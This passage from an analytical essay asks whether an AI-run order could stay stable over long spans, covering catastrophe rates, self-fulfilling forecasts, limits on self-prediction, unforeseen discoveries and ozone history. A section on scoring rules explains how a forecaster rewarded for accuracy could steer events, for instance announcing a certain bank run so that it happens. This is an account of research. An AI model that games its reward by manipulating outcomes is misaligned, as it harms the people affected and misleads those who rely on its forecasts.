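Critics reply that survival is evidence that *P* is low. If *Q* is zero, the chance of both surviving and finding a clean record is 1 − *P*, which is 90% if *P* is 10% but only 10% if *P* is 90%. Someone who has survived many rounds of Russian roulette has good reason to suspect that the gun is empty, even though he could not have concluded anything had he died. A defender of the shadow could answer that in a universe with enough planets, some observers will exist and find clean records whatever the rate of catastrophes. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. An order judging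 its own centuries without a catastrophe is much more like the roulette player, because it existed at the start and could have failed. It can reasonably count those centuries as evidence that its risk is low.

The bias also matters less for disasters that people can survive, including the solar storms and probably most super-eruptions. It does not affect records from places where nobody had to survive, such as the Moon. Moon rocks from the Apollo missions preserve a record of the average flow of solar particles over roughly a million years. Vasilyev and colleagues report that this average was several times higher than in the last complete solar cycle, and that extreme storms could account for the difference. This agrees with the tree-ring record and gives no sign of a larger kind of storm missing from it.

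In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the length of human survival to estimate an upper limit on the total risk of extinction from natural causes, including those nobody has conceived of. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They concluded that the yearly probability of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, because at that rate the chance of surviving so long would be less than one in a million. They also concluded that it is probably below 1 in 87,000, a rate at which the chance would be 10%. Using the roughly two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, they put the probable limit at 1 in 870,000. They tested several models of observation selection and judged that it was unlikely to change these limits much.

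Even the lowest of these limits is above the 7 in 10 million per year that an order can tolerate, so the records can't establish that the order is safe enough. The limits also concern the survival of a species. Bands of hunter-gatherers survived the Toba eruption, but that is weak evidence that a state would have. On the other hand, a disease that killed every human might leave an AI system running.

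### When the calculation itself may be wrong

An order could try to avoid the shortage of data by calculating a hazard from physics. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained the difficulty in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider as their main example. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

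*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*)*P*(not *A*).

Suppose an order accepts the X-ray estimate that superflares occur once in a million years, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the true rate is once a century. The annual probability of a superflare is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. About 99% of that comes from the chance that the estimate is wrong, so making the million-year figure more precise would hardly change the result.

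For human extinction, the long record of survival limits how much harm such a mistake can do. Even if a calculation is wrong, the natural risk is probably still below 1 in 87,000 per year, so a 1% chance of error adds a risk of about 1 in 9 million, which an order could tolerate. This limit applies only to dangers that threatened people in the past, so it gives no assurance about satellites or computer networks, which Stone Age humans did not have.

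### What a dispersed order would survive

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that an AI civilisation would survive nearly all of these events, whatever their exact frequency. They cite Ord's 2020 estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century. That is one in a million per year, and this risk alone would give an order only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But the estimate is for humans, who depend on crops, and large impacts and eruptions are global threats mainly because their dust can block sunlight for several years. An AI civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. Biological diseases would not affect it, and it could probably deflect asteroids.

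The paper's exception is an object large enough to melt the Earth's surface. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was the largest to hit the Earth in 100 million years, and it did most of its worldwide damage through the atmosphere. Much larger objects hit considerably less often, and an order with colonies on other planets might survive even such an impact.

This reply is strong because it holds whether super-eruptions come every 17,000 years or every 78,000. It works less well if the order's goals involve people. For example, an order meant to ensure that people always make collective decisions democratically would fail if five years without harvests killed the population, even if its machines were undamaged. Such an order would have to protect food for everyone as well as electricity for itself, and keep those stores ready for the many thousands of years between eruptions.

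Dispersal also protects the order's hardware better than its working arrangements. An impact that melts the planet's surface adds to the hazard rate, but an order confined to the Earth could not survive it by changing its rules. The argument from novel shocks concerns disasters that leave the order intact but make its rules unworkable, and these are probably much more common. If extreme solar storms occur once every 1,500 years on average, an order would meet about 670 of them in a million years. The Earth's magnetic field weakens several times in a million years, and a few of the storms would probably arrive during those periods and do more damage.

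Suppose an order's basic rules make a decision valid only once copies of its AI on every continent have agreed, and the copies communicate by satellite. A storm like the one in 775 might destroy the satellites but leave the copies unharmed. The order could then make no valid decision, even to switch to cables, until somebody set the rule aside. A designer who knew about such storms would have written in an exception, but no designer could have known about them before 2012.

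## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose an authority that everyone trusts announces that a bank will probably suffer a run tomorrow. Even a sound bank lends out most of its deposits and can't repay everyone at once, so customers who believe the announcement have good reason to withdraw their money before others do. Enough of them do so that the bank fails. If the authority had announced that a run was unlikely, most customers would have left their money in the bank, and that forecast would also have been right.

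People respond to forecasts, unlike volcanoes and solar flares, so a forecast about people can change what happens. A self-fulfilling forecast helps to bring about what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, using a bank run as an example. A self-defeating forecast makes the predicted event less likely, as when a warning of a grain shortage leads a government to buy grain in time. An AI-managed order would constantly publish forecasts and act on them, so it would also have to predict the effects of its own forecasts.

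### When an announced forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that at least one forecast will still come true after it is announced if people's reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*).

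Let *p* be the announced probability of a bank run and *f*(*p*) the actual probability once people have heard the announcement. A correct forecast is a fixed point, a value at which *f*(*p*) = *p*. Suppose a run has a 20% chance if the authority announces 0%, and every percentage point it announces adds half a point. Then

*f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*, which equals *p* when *p* = 0.4.

Suppose announcing a 20% chance of an event makes the true chance 30%, and announcing 60% makes it 50%. If the effect is linear, only a forecast of 40% remains correct once announced. The same method works when a warning partly defeats itself. If a grain shortage has a 90% chance when the government announces a 0% risk, and each percentage point announced lowers that chance by half a point, the correct forecast is 60%.

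The proof for a single probability is short. The actual probability can't be below 0 when the authority announces 0, or above 1 when it announces 1. The graph of *f* therefore starts on or above the diagonal line where *f*(*p*) = *p* and ends on or below it, so if the curve is unbroken, it must meet the line somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once. Real reactions are not continuous, because the number of depositors who react is always a whole number, but if every jump is tiny, some forecast will be wrong by only a tiny amount.

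There may be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank for which

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if announced. If the authority keeps revising its announcement to match the latest actual probability, an announcement that starts at 59% will drift to 10%, and one that starts at 61% will drift to 90%. Even perfect knowledge of the depositors would not determine which forecast the authority should announce.

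An opponent who reacts to a forecast can make every possible forecast wrong. Suppose an order announces the probability that a saboteur will attack its northern port rather than its southern one. If the announced probability is above 50%, the saboteur attacks the southern port, so the forecast should have been 0%. Otherwise the saboteur attacks the northern port, and it should have been 100%. Keeping the forecast secret would help only until the order acted on it, because the saboteur could watch where the guards went.

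Institutions that try to help people can also produce sudden jumps in outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils' actual chance of graduating jumps if their predicted chance falls below a cutoff. Schools often use such cutoffs to decide who gets extra help. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even otherwise well-behaved economies may also lack a statistically correct public prediction, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

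### Learning how people react

An order would have to learn *f* from experience. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) created the standard framework for studying this. In it, θ stands for the settings of a forecasting model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. For example, a bank whose model rates a borrower as risky may charge more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

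Let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the loss, or penalty for error, when a model with settings θ meets an outcome *z*. A model is stable if no other model would have done better on the data that this model produced:

θ_S = argmin over θ of the average of ℓ(*z*; θ), with *z* drawn from D(θ_S).

A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that it would itself produce:

θ_O = argmin over θ of the average of ℓ(*z*; θ), with *z* drawn from D(θ).

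Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. Its average squared error is slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable.

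Forecasters usually deal with a changing world by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the distribution of data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how fast the loss function's slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error of a single probability, β and γ are equal, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. In the example where each announced point adds half a point to the chance of a run, ε is 0.5, so each revision halves the remaining error. In the example with three correct forecasts, the actual probability rises by about 1.2 points for each announced point near 60%, so revisions move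 away from 60%. Against the saboteur, a forecast retrained on the latest attack would alternate between 100% and 0% forever.

Strong reactions also make stable models harder to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that the problem abruptly becomes PPAD-hard once reactions exceed the limit for retraining, which means that computer scientists know no efficient general method for solving it. A more intelligent forecaster might still solve many particular cases.

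Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. If a learning method's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, a random mixture of the models it produces along the way becomes stable, however people react. The result also covers several forecasters who influence the same data, and reactions that depend on past forecasts. But a stable forecast may be useless. If the order used its whole record of attacks to predict the saboteur, its forecasts would settle close to 50%. No forecast does better against such an opponent, but this one wouldn't help the order decide which port to guard.

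Perdomo's 2025 paper has a similar result for calibrated forecasts, in which events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. A forecaster can always find such forecasts efficiently by randomising, even when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in how people react. Perdomo also shows that these forecasts may be of little use. In his example, the actual probability is one percentage point above any announcement up to 50% and one point below any higher one. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and very slightly more is calibrated on average, but has a squared error of about 0.25, no better than guessing. A forecaster who always announces 0% has an error of only 0.01, because that announcement makes the event happen only 1% of the time.

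All these methods learn by using a model and observing the results. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data, and studies how to reach stability with fewer deployments. An order that could learn how depositors react only by making announcements might have to cause several bank runs to learn it. The guarantees also concern average performance, and a good average over many panics of a new kind would not help an order that the first one destroyed.

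### What happens when forecasters are rewarded for accuracy

The order would also need to decide how to train or reward its forecasters. With a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real beliefs, but only if the report cannot affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can otherwise reward experts for manipulating the world.

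The bank with three correct forecasts is a severe example of this problem. The table lists several possible announcements, with the actual chance of a run and the expected Brier score (lower is better) for each.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

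No announcement scores better than a 100% chance of a run. A forecaster trained only to minimise its Brier score would therefore announce that a run was certain, which would make one almost certain. It would do this without aiming to harm the bank, because a failed bank is easier to predict than one whose customers are undecided.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how people might react to a forecast, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly correct, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

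When there are only two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as desired. However, the stakes become extremely uneven, which Oesterheld and colleagues compare to paying an expert millions of dollars for accurate forecasts near two-thirds and a few cents for accurate forecasts near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error. When several forecasts would be correct, the two-outcome rule still makes the forecaster prefer either the highest or the lowest, so the forecaster could predict a 90% chance of a run rather than a 10% chance.

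Chan proposes a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training the forecaster to treat the probabilities of outcomes as fixed while it chooses its report, then updating those probabilities and repeating. The forecaster then no longer gains by steering events, and under suitable conditions it settles on a correct forecast, though which one depends on where it started. At the example bank, a forecaster that began at 61% would still end at 90%, so removing the incentive to manipulate would not by itself protect the bank.

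### Predicting oneself and one's rivals

To predict the distant future, a planner must predict its own decisions, since they will help shape it. But an agent cannot in general compute its decision before making it. If it simulates itself in full detail, the simulation must include the agent running the simulation, and so on without end. A rougher simulation would finish, but the agent could then respond to the result by deciding differently.

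*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) makes this limit precise. It defines an inference device as anything in the universe that someone can set up to give a yes-or-no answer. A device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value. If the question is whether the device will answer "no", both possible answers are wrong, since answering "no" makes "yes" the correct answer and vice versa. Every device therefore has at least one question it cannot answer correctly.

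This does not depend on chaos, quantum effects or limited computing power. It would hold in a deterministic universe, and even if someone had loaded the correct answer into the device beforehand. Laplace's imagined intelligence therefore could not predict everything if it were part of the world it was predicting.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) presents a related theorem about pairs of devices. Suppose we ask an order's planner whether a rival's planner will answer "yes", and ask the rival's planner whether the order's planner will answer "no". The order's planner is right only if the two answers match, and the rival's only if they differ, so one of them must be wrong, however intelligent both are. The theorem requires the devices to be independent, meaning that setting up one never restricts how the other can be set up. In any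 group of independent devices, at most one can predict all the others.

These theorems leave much room for prediction. For any single quantity, some possible device can infer it, and Wolpert says the limits often don't matter when we care only about particular questions. He also argues, against earlier claims, that a prediction can allow for its own effects, since engineers routinely design control systems that do so. One planner could in principle predict every other planner in the order, provided that none of them could predict it.

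An enemy has good reason to create a question that defeats a prediction device, even though such questions look contrived. A saboteur can do so by finding out the order's forecast and doing the opposite. A more ordinary problem is predicting the order's own future policy, which will depend on evidence and inventions that do not exist yet. The order could make itself predictable by fixing its policy now, but it could not then respond to that evidence.

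### Power as a substitute for prediction

A ruler with enough power may not need to predict events, because it can bring about whatever outcome it announces. For example, a central bank that forecasts no bank runs can make the forecast come true by promising to lend without limit to any sound bank. If customers believe the promise, they have no reason to rush to withdraw their money, and the central bank may never have to lend anything.

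This is a serious objection to the premise that some shocks will be unforeseen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an institution with uncontested power. Such an institution could give similar guarantees about many things besides banks. It could also correct small deviations before they grew, as engineers do with some chaotic systems, and so would need fewer long-range forecasts. Panics, price bubbles and many rebellions might no longer be surprises.

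But an authority that chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts is governing. At the example bank, forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally accurate, so the authority has to choose between them by deciding which outcome it wants. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss proposals for "oracle" AI systems, which would be safer because they would only make forecasts and not pursue goals of their own. But if everyone believed an oracle, it would still set policy whenever it picked one of several correct forecasts.

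Perdomo points out that a forecaster who shapes events can look like one who is very good at predicting them. Officials might then credit the order with foresight it did not have, and trust its forecasts just as much on matters it could not control. One precaution would be to keep separate records of its forecasts for events it can influence and events it cannot. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends assessing how strongly each model can change its surroundings and how serious the changes would be, which would help officials decide where each forecast belongs.

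An order has the least power over natural events. Announcing that a volcano will stay quiet has no effect on the volcano, and an order could at best control the aftermath of an eruption. It would still have to decide beforehand how much food to store, using the short and uncertain geological record.

With uncontested power, the order would deal with rival states more effectively, but it would still face hackers, saboteurs and disloyal insiders who hid their plans. If it watched everyone closely enough to stop them, it would depend heavily on its surveillance systems, which would then become the obvious target. Wolpert's framework treats control as a form of inference, so its limits on inference also mean that no controller inside the world can guarantee every outcome.

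Unknown mechanisms are the greatest difficulty, because a ruler has to know what an outcome depends on to bring it about. In the earlier example, mould spreads between granaries through the machinery that moves the grain. An order that had promised full granaries and didn't know about the mould would react to the first losses by moving grain from healthy granaries to depleted ones. This would spread the mould, and having more machinery would spread it faster.

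## Predicting and steering one's own discoveries

An order could guard against hidden mechanisms such as the granary mould by doing more research. But research also produces shocks, because a discovery lets people and machines do things nobody had planned for. To foresee those shocks, the order would have to know in advance what it would learn.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper turned this difficulty against what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which scholars can predict its course. naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, relates that Popper had his main objections ready by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he announced a refutation. Its core, as McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets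 it out, is two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people dispute that knowledge influences history. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and could not have known what later generations would learn about farming and birth control. Marx's theory may also have influenced history, since capitalists could read it and change their practices to prevent the revolution it predicted.

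The claim about scientific knowledge is harder to establish. Popper's short defence is that if knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will know only tomorrow. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true by definition. Similarly, a professor can't show that students will get some exam answers wrong by pointing out that they can't know answers they don't know, because the exam might not contain any such questions. Popper conceded that his short defence was not a logical proof. He offered a separate, formal proof that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. This proof is closely related to Wolpert's theorems on self-prediction.

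Without the formal proof, the argument needs the empirical premise that there will be important discoveries nobody has anticipated. Mises Wire treats this as likely, given how many there have been. Even then, the argument shows only that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on unforeseeable knowledge. Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under precisely specified conditions.

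An AI-managed order might be able to get around Popper's argument in one way that human societies cannot. A planner far ahead of everyone else could often predict what other people will discover because it has already discovered it, much as a teacher can tell which theorem a pupil is about to find. It could not predict its own discoveries this way, so the discoveries most likely to surprise the order would come from its own research.

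### Foreseeing a discovery without its content

People can sometimes predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will contain. Mises Wire points out that some people foresaw television early in the 20th century with no idea how to build one.

Forecasters may also be able to predict the number of discoveries. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in mathematics, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. If each problem had an independent 9.3% chance (372 divided by 4,000) of yielding a result, a forecaster who knew that figure could have predicted that the total would very likely fall between about 335 and 410, without knowing which problems would be included.

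Real discovery rates are less regular than this. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, which would have meant 1,800 results. Older forecasts of the pace of invention did worse. Fisher and Severini (2025) describe in *Making AI Inevitable* how the historian Henry Adams extended the doubling rate of coal extraction to human thought and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote that people could be more certain of a coming technological singularity than of the technical steps leading to it.

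Even a correct forecast of the number of discoveries helps with only some preparations. An order that expects 400 discoveries next year can hire enough people to check them, but it can't tell whether one of them will be a new poison.

### How well forecasters foresaw AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about dangers to humanity, including advanced AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, that were answered first. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

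| What AI achieved by 2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Anyone who underestimated AI in general would have missed all four outcomes, so the misses are closer to one large error than to four. The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000. An AI-managed order therefore couldn't correct its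 forecasts by always expecting more progress or always expecting less.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still no more accurate than the trend algorithm.

Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate, at least for test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected AI to advance quickly. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system reached 40.7%. They were much less accurate about AI's effects in the world. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that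 OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Those consequences would matter more to an AI-managed order than the test scores.

AI continued to progress faster than expected in 2026. Several AI systems got perfect marks at that July's Mathematical Olympiad, according to *hurtling through 2026*. In November, a dinner guest asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether AI was still several years away from proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson told the guest not to be sure of that. The next morning, Aaronson woke to news of the proof, as he recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

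### Results that experts did not expect

Experts also have beliefs about the answers to open problems. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, mathematicians thought for millennia that the fastest way to multiply was the schoolbook method, which takes about *n*² steps for two *n*-digit numbers. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, then 23, found a faster method. Mathematicians came to suspect that the limit was about *n* log *n* steps, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that takes about that many.

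The October 2026 release included an algorithm that needs about *n*(log *n*)^0.9999999999999 steps, which showed that the suspected limit was wrong (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). The gain is minute, and Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for it. Henry (2025) notes that even the 2019 method is faster than simpler ones only for numbers above 2^(1729^12), which no computer could store.

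Matrix multiplication produced a larger surprise. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^ω steps, and ω can't be less than 2, because there are *n*² entries to write down. According to Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), the best known upper limit on ω fell from 2.376 in 1990 to 2.371177 in August 2026, a drop of about 0.005 in 36 years. In October OpenAI proved a limit of 2.25, a drop about 25 times as large. On 24 November it proved that ω is exactly 2.25. Many experts had been extremely confident that ω was 2, according to Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). Aaronson had doubted it, but only because he saw no strong argument either way. He also hadn't expected a proof that ω is above 2 to come much sooner than a solution to P versus NP, the central open problem of his field.

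Other reversals followed. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, mentions that an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic puzzles. But experts were often right. They had hardly doubted that randomness gives no extra power to computers with very little memory, and the October release included a proof of this. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured in 2009 that quantum computers have no great advantage on a certain class of problems, and AI proved them correct in November 2026. These are results that one blogger found striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts are wrong.

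Wrong beliefs of this sort matter most when something has been built on them. Copies of an AI that govern together need to verify that a message comes from another copy. The current method is digital signatures, which are safe only if certain calculations are too slow to carry out, as people now believe. Aaronson expects some new algorithms to break encryption systems now in use. He is "virtually certain" that AI companies already hold major unpublished results in this area, but much less sure what they are. An order with the same uncertainty could still prepare by running several unrelated signature schemes at once. But if its founding rules accepted only one scheme as proof of a command, a mathematical paper that broke the scheme could leave the order unable to issue a trustworthy command to replace it.

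### The Collingridge dilemma

People can understand a discovery without being able to predict its effects. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change or abandon it, but can't yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time those effects appear, industries, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

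Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a well-documented case. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed them as refrigerants in 1928 to replace poisonous or flammable gases. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated their safety to the American Chemical Society by inhaling the vapour and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, foams and air conditioners. In 1973 James Lovelock, who had detected them in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

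A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the freed chlorine destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. By then, 46 years after CFCs were invented, industry was making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Molina and Rowland's theory had implied a slow, worldwide loss, and nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve production, and within five years they tightened it to a near-total ban in rich countries from 1996. Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover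 until around 2066.

Ozone loss could easily have been worse. The chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that industry might have used bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds, and bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently. The world could then have had an ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it.

Uncontested power would help an AI-managed order with one half of the dilemma, acting on a warning, but would not bring the warning any sooner. Such an order could close the factories in the year of the first warning, even if the manufacturers objected. It would still have to replace every refrigerator that kept food and medicine cold, and it could not remove the gas already in the air.

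Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume that they will make mistakes and to choose technologies that let them detect those mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. This advice favours small units over huge ones, short construction times over long ones, and keeping alternatives available. The Montreal Protocol partly fits it, because members could tighten the agreed cuts without negotiating a new treaty.

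Later writers have questioned how general the dilemma is. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argued in 2010 that it assumes near-total ignorance at the start, whereas much modern research has declared aims that outsiders can assess early. Audley Genus and Andy Stirling, who were more sympathetic, wrote in 2018 that keeping options open should be combined with more accountability for those who choose among them. Liebert and Schmidt's point applies to effects that follow from a technology's purpose, but knowing that CFCs were developed as refrigerants would not have helped anyone predict their damage to the ozone layer.

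Collingridge's remedy is also limited when the harm comes from knowledge itself, as with a method of breaking signatures. An order can dismantle a factory, but it would be very hard to make everyone forget how the factory worked.

### Stopping research

A change-proof order could try to avoid all this by halting research, which would also help to protect its values from drift.

An order that froze its technology would lose the means of discovering dangers it already faces. If it had done so in 1970, it would have kept making CFCs without ever learning what they did. In 2009 a NASA team led by Paul Newman simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. A frozen order would have held production steady, so the damage would have come more slowly, but it would have seen harvests fail and skin cancer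 increase without knowing why. Similarly, an order frozen in 2011 would not have known that extreme solar storms happen.

A milder rule that let scientists observe nature but banned new inventions would still limit observation, which needs new instruments. Lovelock found CFCs in clean ocean air with an extremely sensitive detector he had invented in the 1950s. Observation also leads to inventions that nobody was looking for. The chemists who discovered nuclear fission in 1938 were trying to find out what happens to uranium when neutrons hit it.

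The order would also have to stop everyone else from making the discoveries it bans. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but *AGI and Lock-in* recounts that it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A worldwide order would face no foreign fleets, but its own inhabitants could still break the ban. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If discoveries are that cheap, enforcing a ban means watching almost every powerful computer.

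Even loyal systems might break the ban by accident. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that an OpenAI model's paper on matrix multiplication also answered a question from the 1970s about how hard it is to check a list for duplicates. Nobody at OpenAI noticed, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out after publication. An AI told only to repair a power grid could make discoveries in much the same way. The order could never be sure its ban was working, because a secret or unnoticed discovery looks the same from outside as no discovery.

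*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant order might not need to stop research, because if it already controls most of the world's resources and any number of loyal AI systems, a new technology is unlikely to let a powerless faction overthrow it. This is plausible for weapons, which the order could copy. It is less convincing for a discovery that turns the order's own systems against it, such as a way to forge its commands. The argument also does not cover accidents like the loss of ozone.

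### Testing discoveries before release

A second policy would let research continue in sealed laboratories and release only what passes testing. This keeps the benefits of discovery and follows Collingridge's advice, since the order could still easily abandon anything it had not released.

Testers can only look for harms they have in mind. Midgley tested CFCs for toxicity and flammability, and they passed. The damage to ozone depended on decades of emissions and on conditions in the upper atmosphere, which nobody would have reproduced in a laboratory without already suspecting the chemistry. A superintelligent tester could simulate far more possible effects, but it would still have to include the right mechanism in the simulation.

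The order would need extremely reliable tests. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 discovery in 10,000 would destroy the order if released, and that tests catch 99% of these. Each release then carries a one-in-a-million risk, and the order's chance of survival falls to a half after about 690,000 releases. To keep that chance over a million years, the order would have to average fewer than one release a year. At 372 a year, the number OpenAI published in a single day, its chance of survival would fall to a half in about 1,900 years.

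The order could not confirm from experience that its tests were this good. By the rule of three, it would need three million releases without a disaster to show that the risk per release is below one in a million, and given these numbers it would probably not survive that many.

### Hurrying to technological maturity

The remaining policy is to reach technological maturity as soon as possible, so that no important discoveries are left to make. MacAskill argues in an essay for Forethought that upheavals from new technology would become rarer well before then, as fewer innovations remained to be found.

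This policy has a mathematical advantage. If discoveries keep arriving for ever at even a slow, steady rate, and each carries the same small risk, one will eventually destroy the order, whereas a finite number of discoveries carries a finite total risk. On the invented figures above, an order with fewer than 690,000 discoveries still to make would have a better than even chance of surviving them all, and would then be permanently safe from this kind of shock. It would also have every tool that physics allows to deal with asteroids, eruptions and the ageing Sun.

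Haste would make the tests less reliable, however. If they caught 90% of the ruinous discoveries instead of 99%, the order could tolerate only about 69,000 discoveries. Some effects would also take years to appear, however fast the research went. An AI that did a century of research in a decade might invent fifty substances as useful as CFCs before the first had spread through the atmosphere, and the order would already depend on all of them when the warnings began. Simulation could shorten the wait only for effects that the order already knew how to model.

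The order also could not easily tell when almost nothing remained to be found, because slow progress is a poor sign of it. For 36 years the limits on matrix multiplication fell by tiny amounts, and then one result lowered them 25 times as far as all of that work had. The Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, had a similar history. The best method took about *n* log *n* steps from the 1960s until October 2026, when OpenAI produced a barely faster algorithm. Seven weeks later OpenAI had reduced the figure to roughly *n* times the square root of log *n*.

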